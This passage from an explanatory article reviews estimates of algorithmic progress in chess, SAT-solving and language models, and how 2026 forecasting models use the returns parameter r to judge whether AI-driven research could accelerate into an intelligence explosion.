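| SAT-solving | 3.54 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but each estimate uses a single average rate of progress and measures effort by the number of authors publishing in the field. For SAT-solving, Erdil and colleagues assumed that software efficiency had doubled every two years, as hardware had, because Fichte and colleagues had credited algorithms with at least as much of the progress as hardware. But software's share in Fichte and colleagues' experiment depends heavily on whether the gain from hardware or the gain from software is counted first.

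Epoch AI gives the Stockfish estimate more weight than the other four because the Stockfish data are better. That is a reasonable way to account for measurement quality, but computer vision and reinforcement learning are much closer to the research that forecasters want to predict.

### Algorithmic progress in language models

An analysis of hundreds of language models estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that figure by removing individual improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more computing it needed to reach the same accuracy. Multiplying the separate savings, including the saving from replacing the older LSTM with a transformer, gave a factor of 21.7. Together, the improvements reduced the computing needed by a factor of only 7.9, because their benefits overlapped.

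Most of the larger gains appeared only when Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, where they estimated a total gain of 3,360 times. Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for another 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Both save more as training compute grows, much as better pruning in chess saves more as searches get deeper.

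Here too, whether hardware or algorithms improved more depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at a very small training budget, algorithms may have become only about 20 times as efficient, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from Moore's law in ten years. At 2023 budgets, algorithms had improved far more than hardware.

These figures are extrapolated a long way, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The total is also sensitive to how quickly the LSTM improves with more computing. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data, which may have contributed a good deal.

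They criticise forecasts that assume efficiency will improve smoothly and exponentially whatever the amount of computing. Their results suggest long periods of small refinements, with an occasional large change of design. If most gains need ever larger training runs, a slowdown in computing would also slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI had raised the same possibility when discussing chess, because hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates and faster machines may have let researchers explore more complex ideas.

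### What forecasting models used in 2026

Chan and colleagues keep the r = 1 threshold but don't use the chess estimate. They take their values from work on three areas of AI research by Ho, who also co-authored the Stockfish estimate, and Whitfill. The central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1, so moving from chess to AI data has not settled whether r is above or below the threshold.

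The forecast depends heavily on the choice of data. With Chan and colleagues' averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. With the Stockfish values and the same starting point, nine doublings would take about 52 months, and progress would slow to 59% of its original rate.

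Chan and colleagues warn that their higher estimates come from a period when computing grew rapidly. If some software gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, r would be lower when the stock of computers is fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them could raise r.

Even a reliable value of r might not settle whether AI progress would run away. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the r > 1 condition applies if research labour can readily replace computing in experiments. If it can't, the extra AI researchers soon run short of computing. Runaway progress then requires a much stronger condition, under which even a constant number of human researchers would produce runaway progress.

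*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also keeps a threshold of 1 but distinguishes two ways better AI increases research capacity. More efficient software increases effective compute, and more capable software reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. In the long run, the slower of these two effects determines how fast research capacity grows. Chess can provide evidence on how quickly ideas get harder to find, but not on either of these effects, because Stockfish doesn't do the research that improves it.
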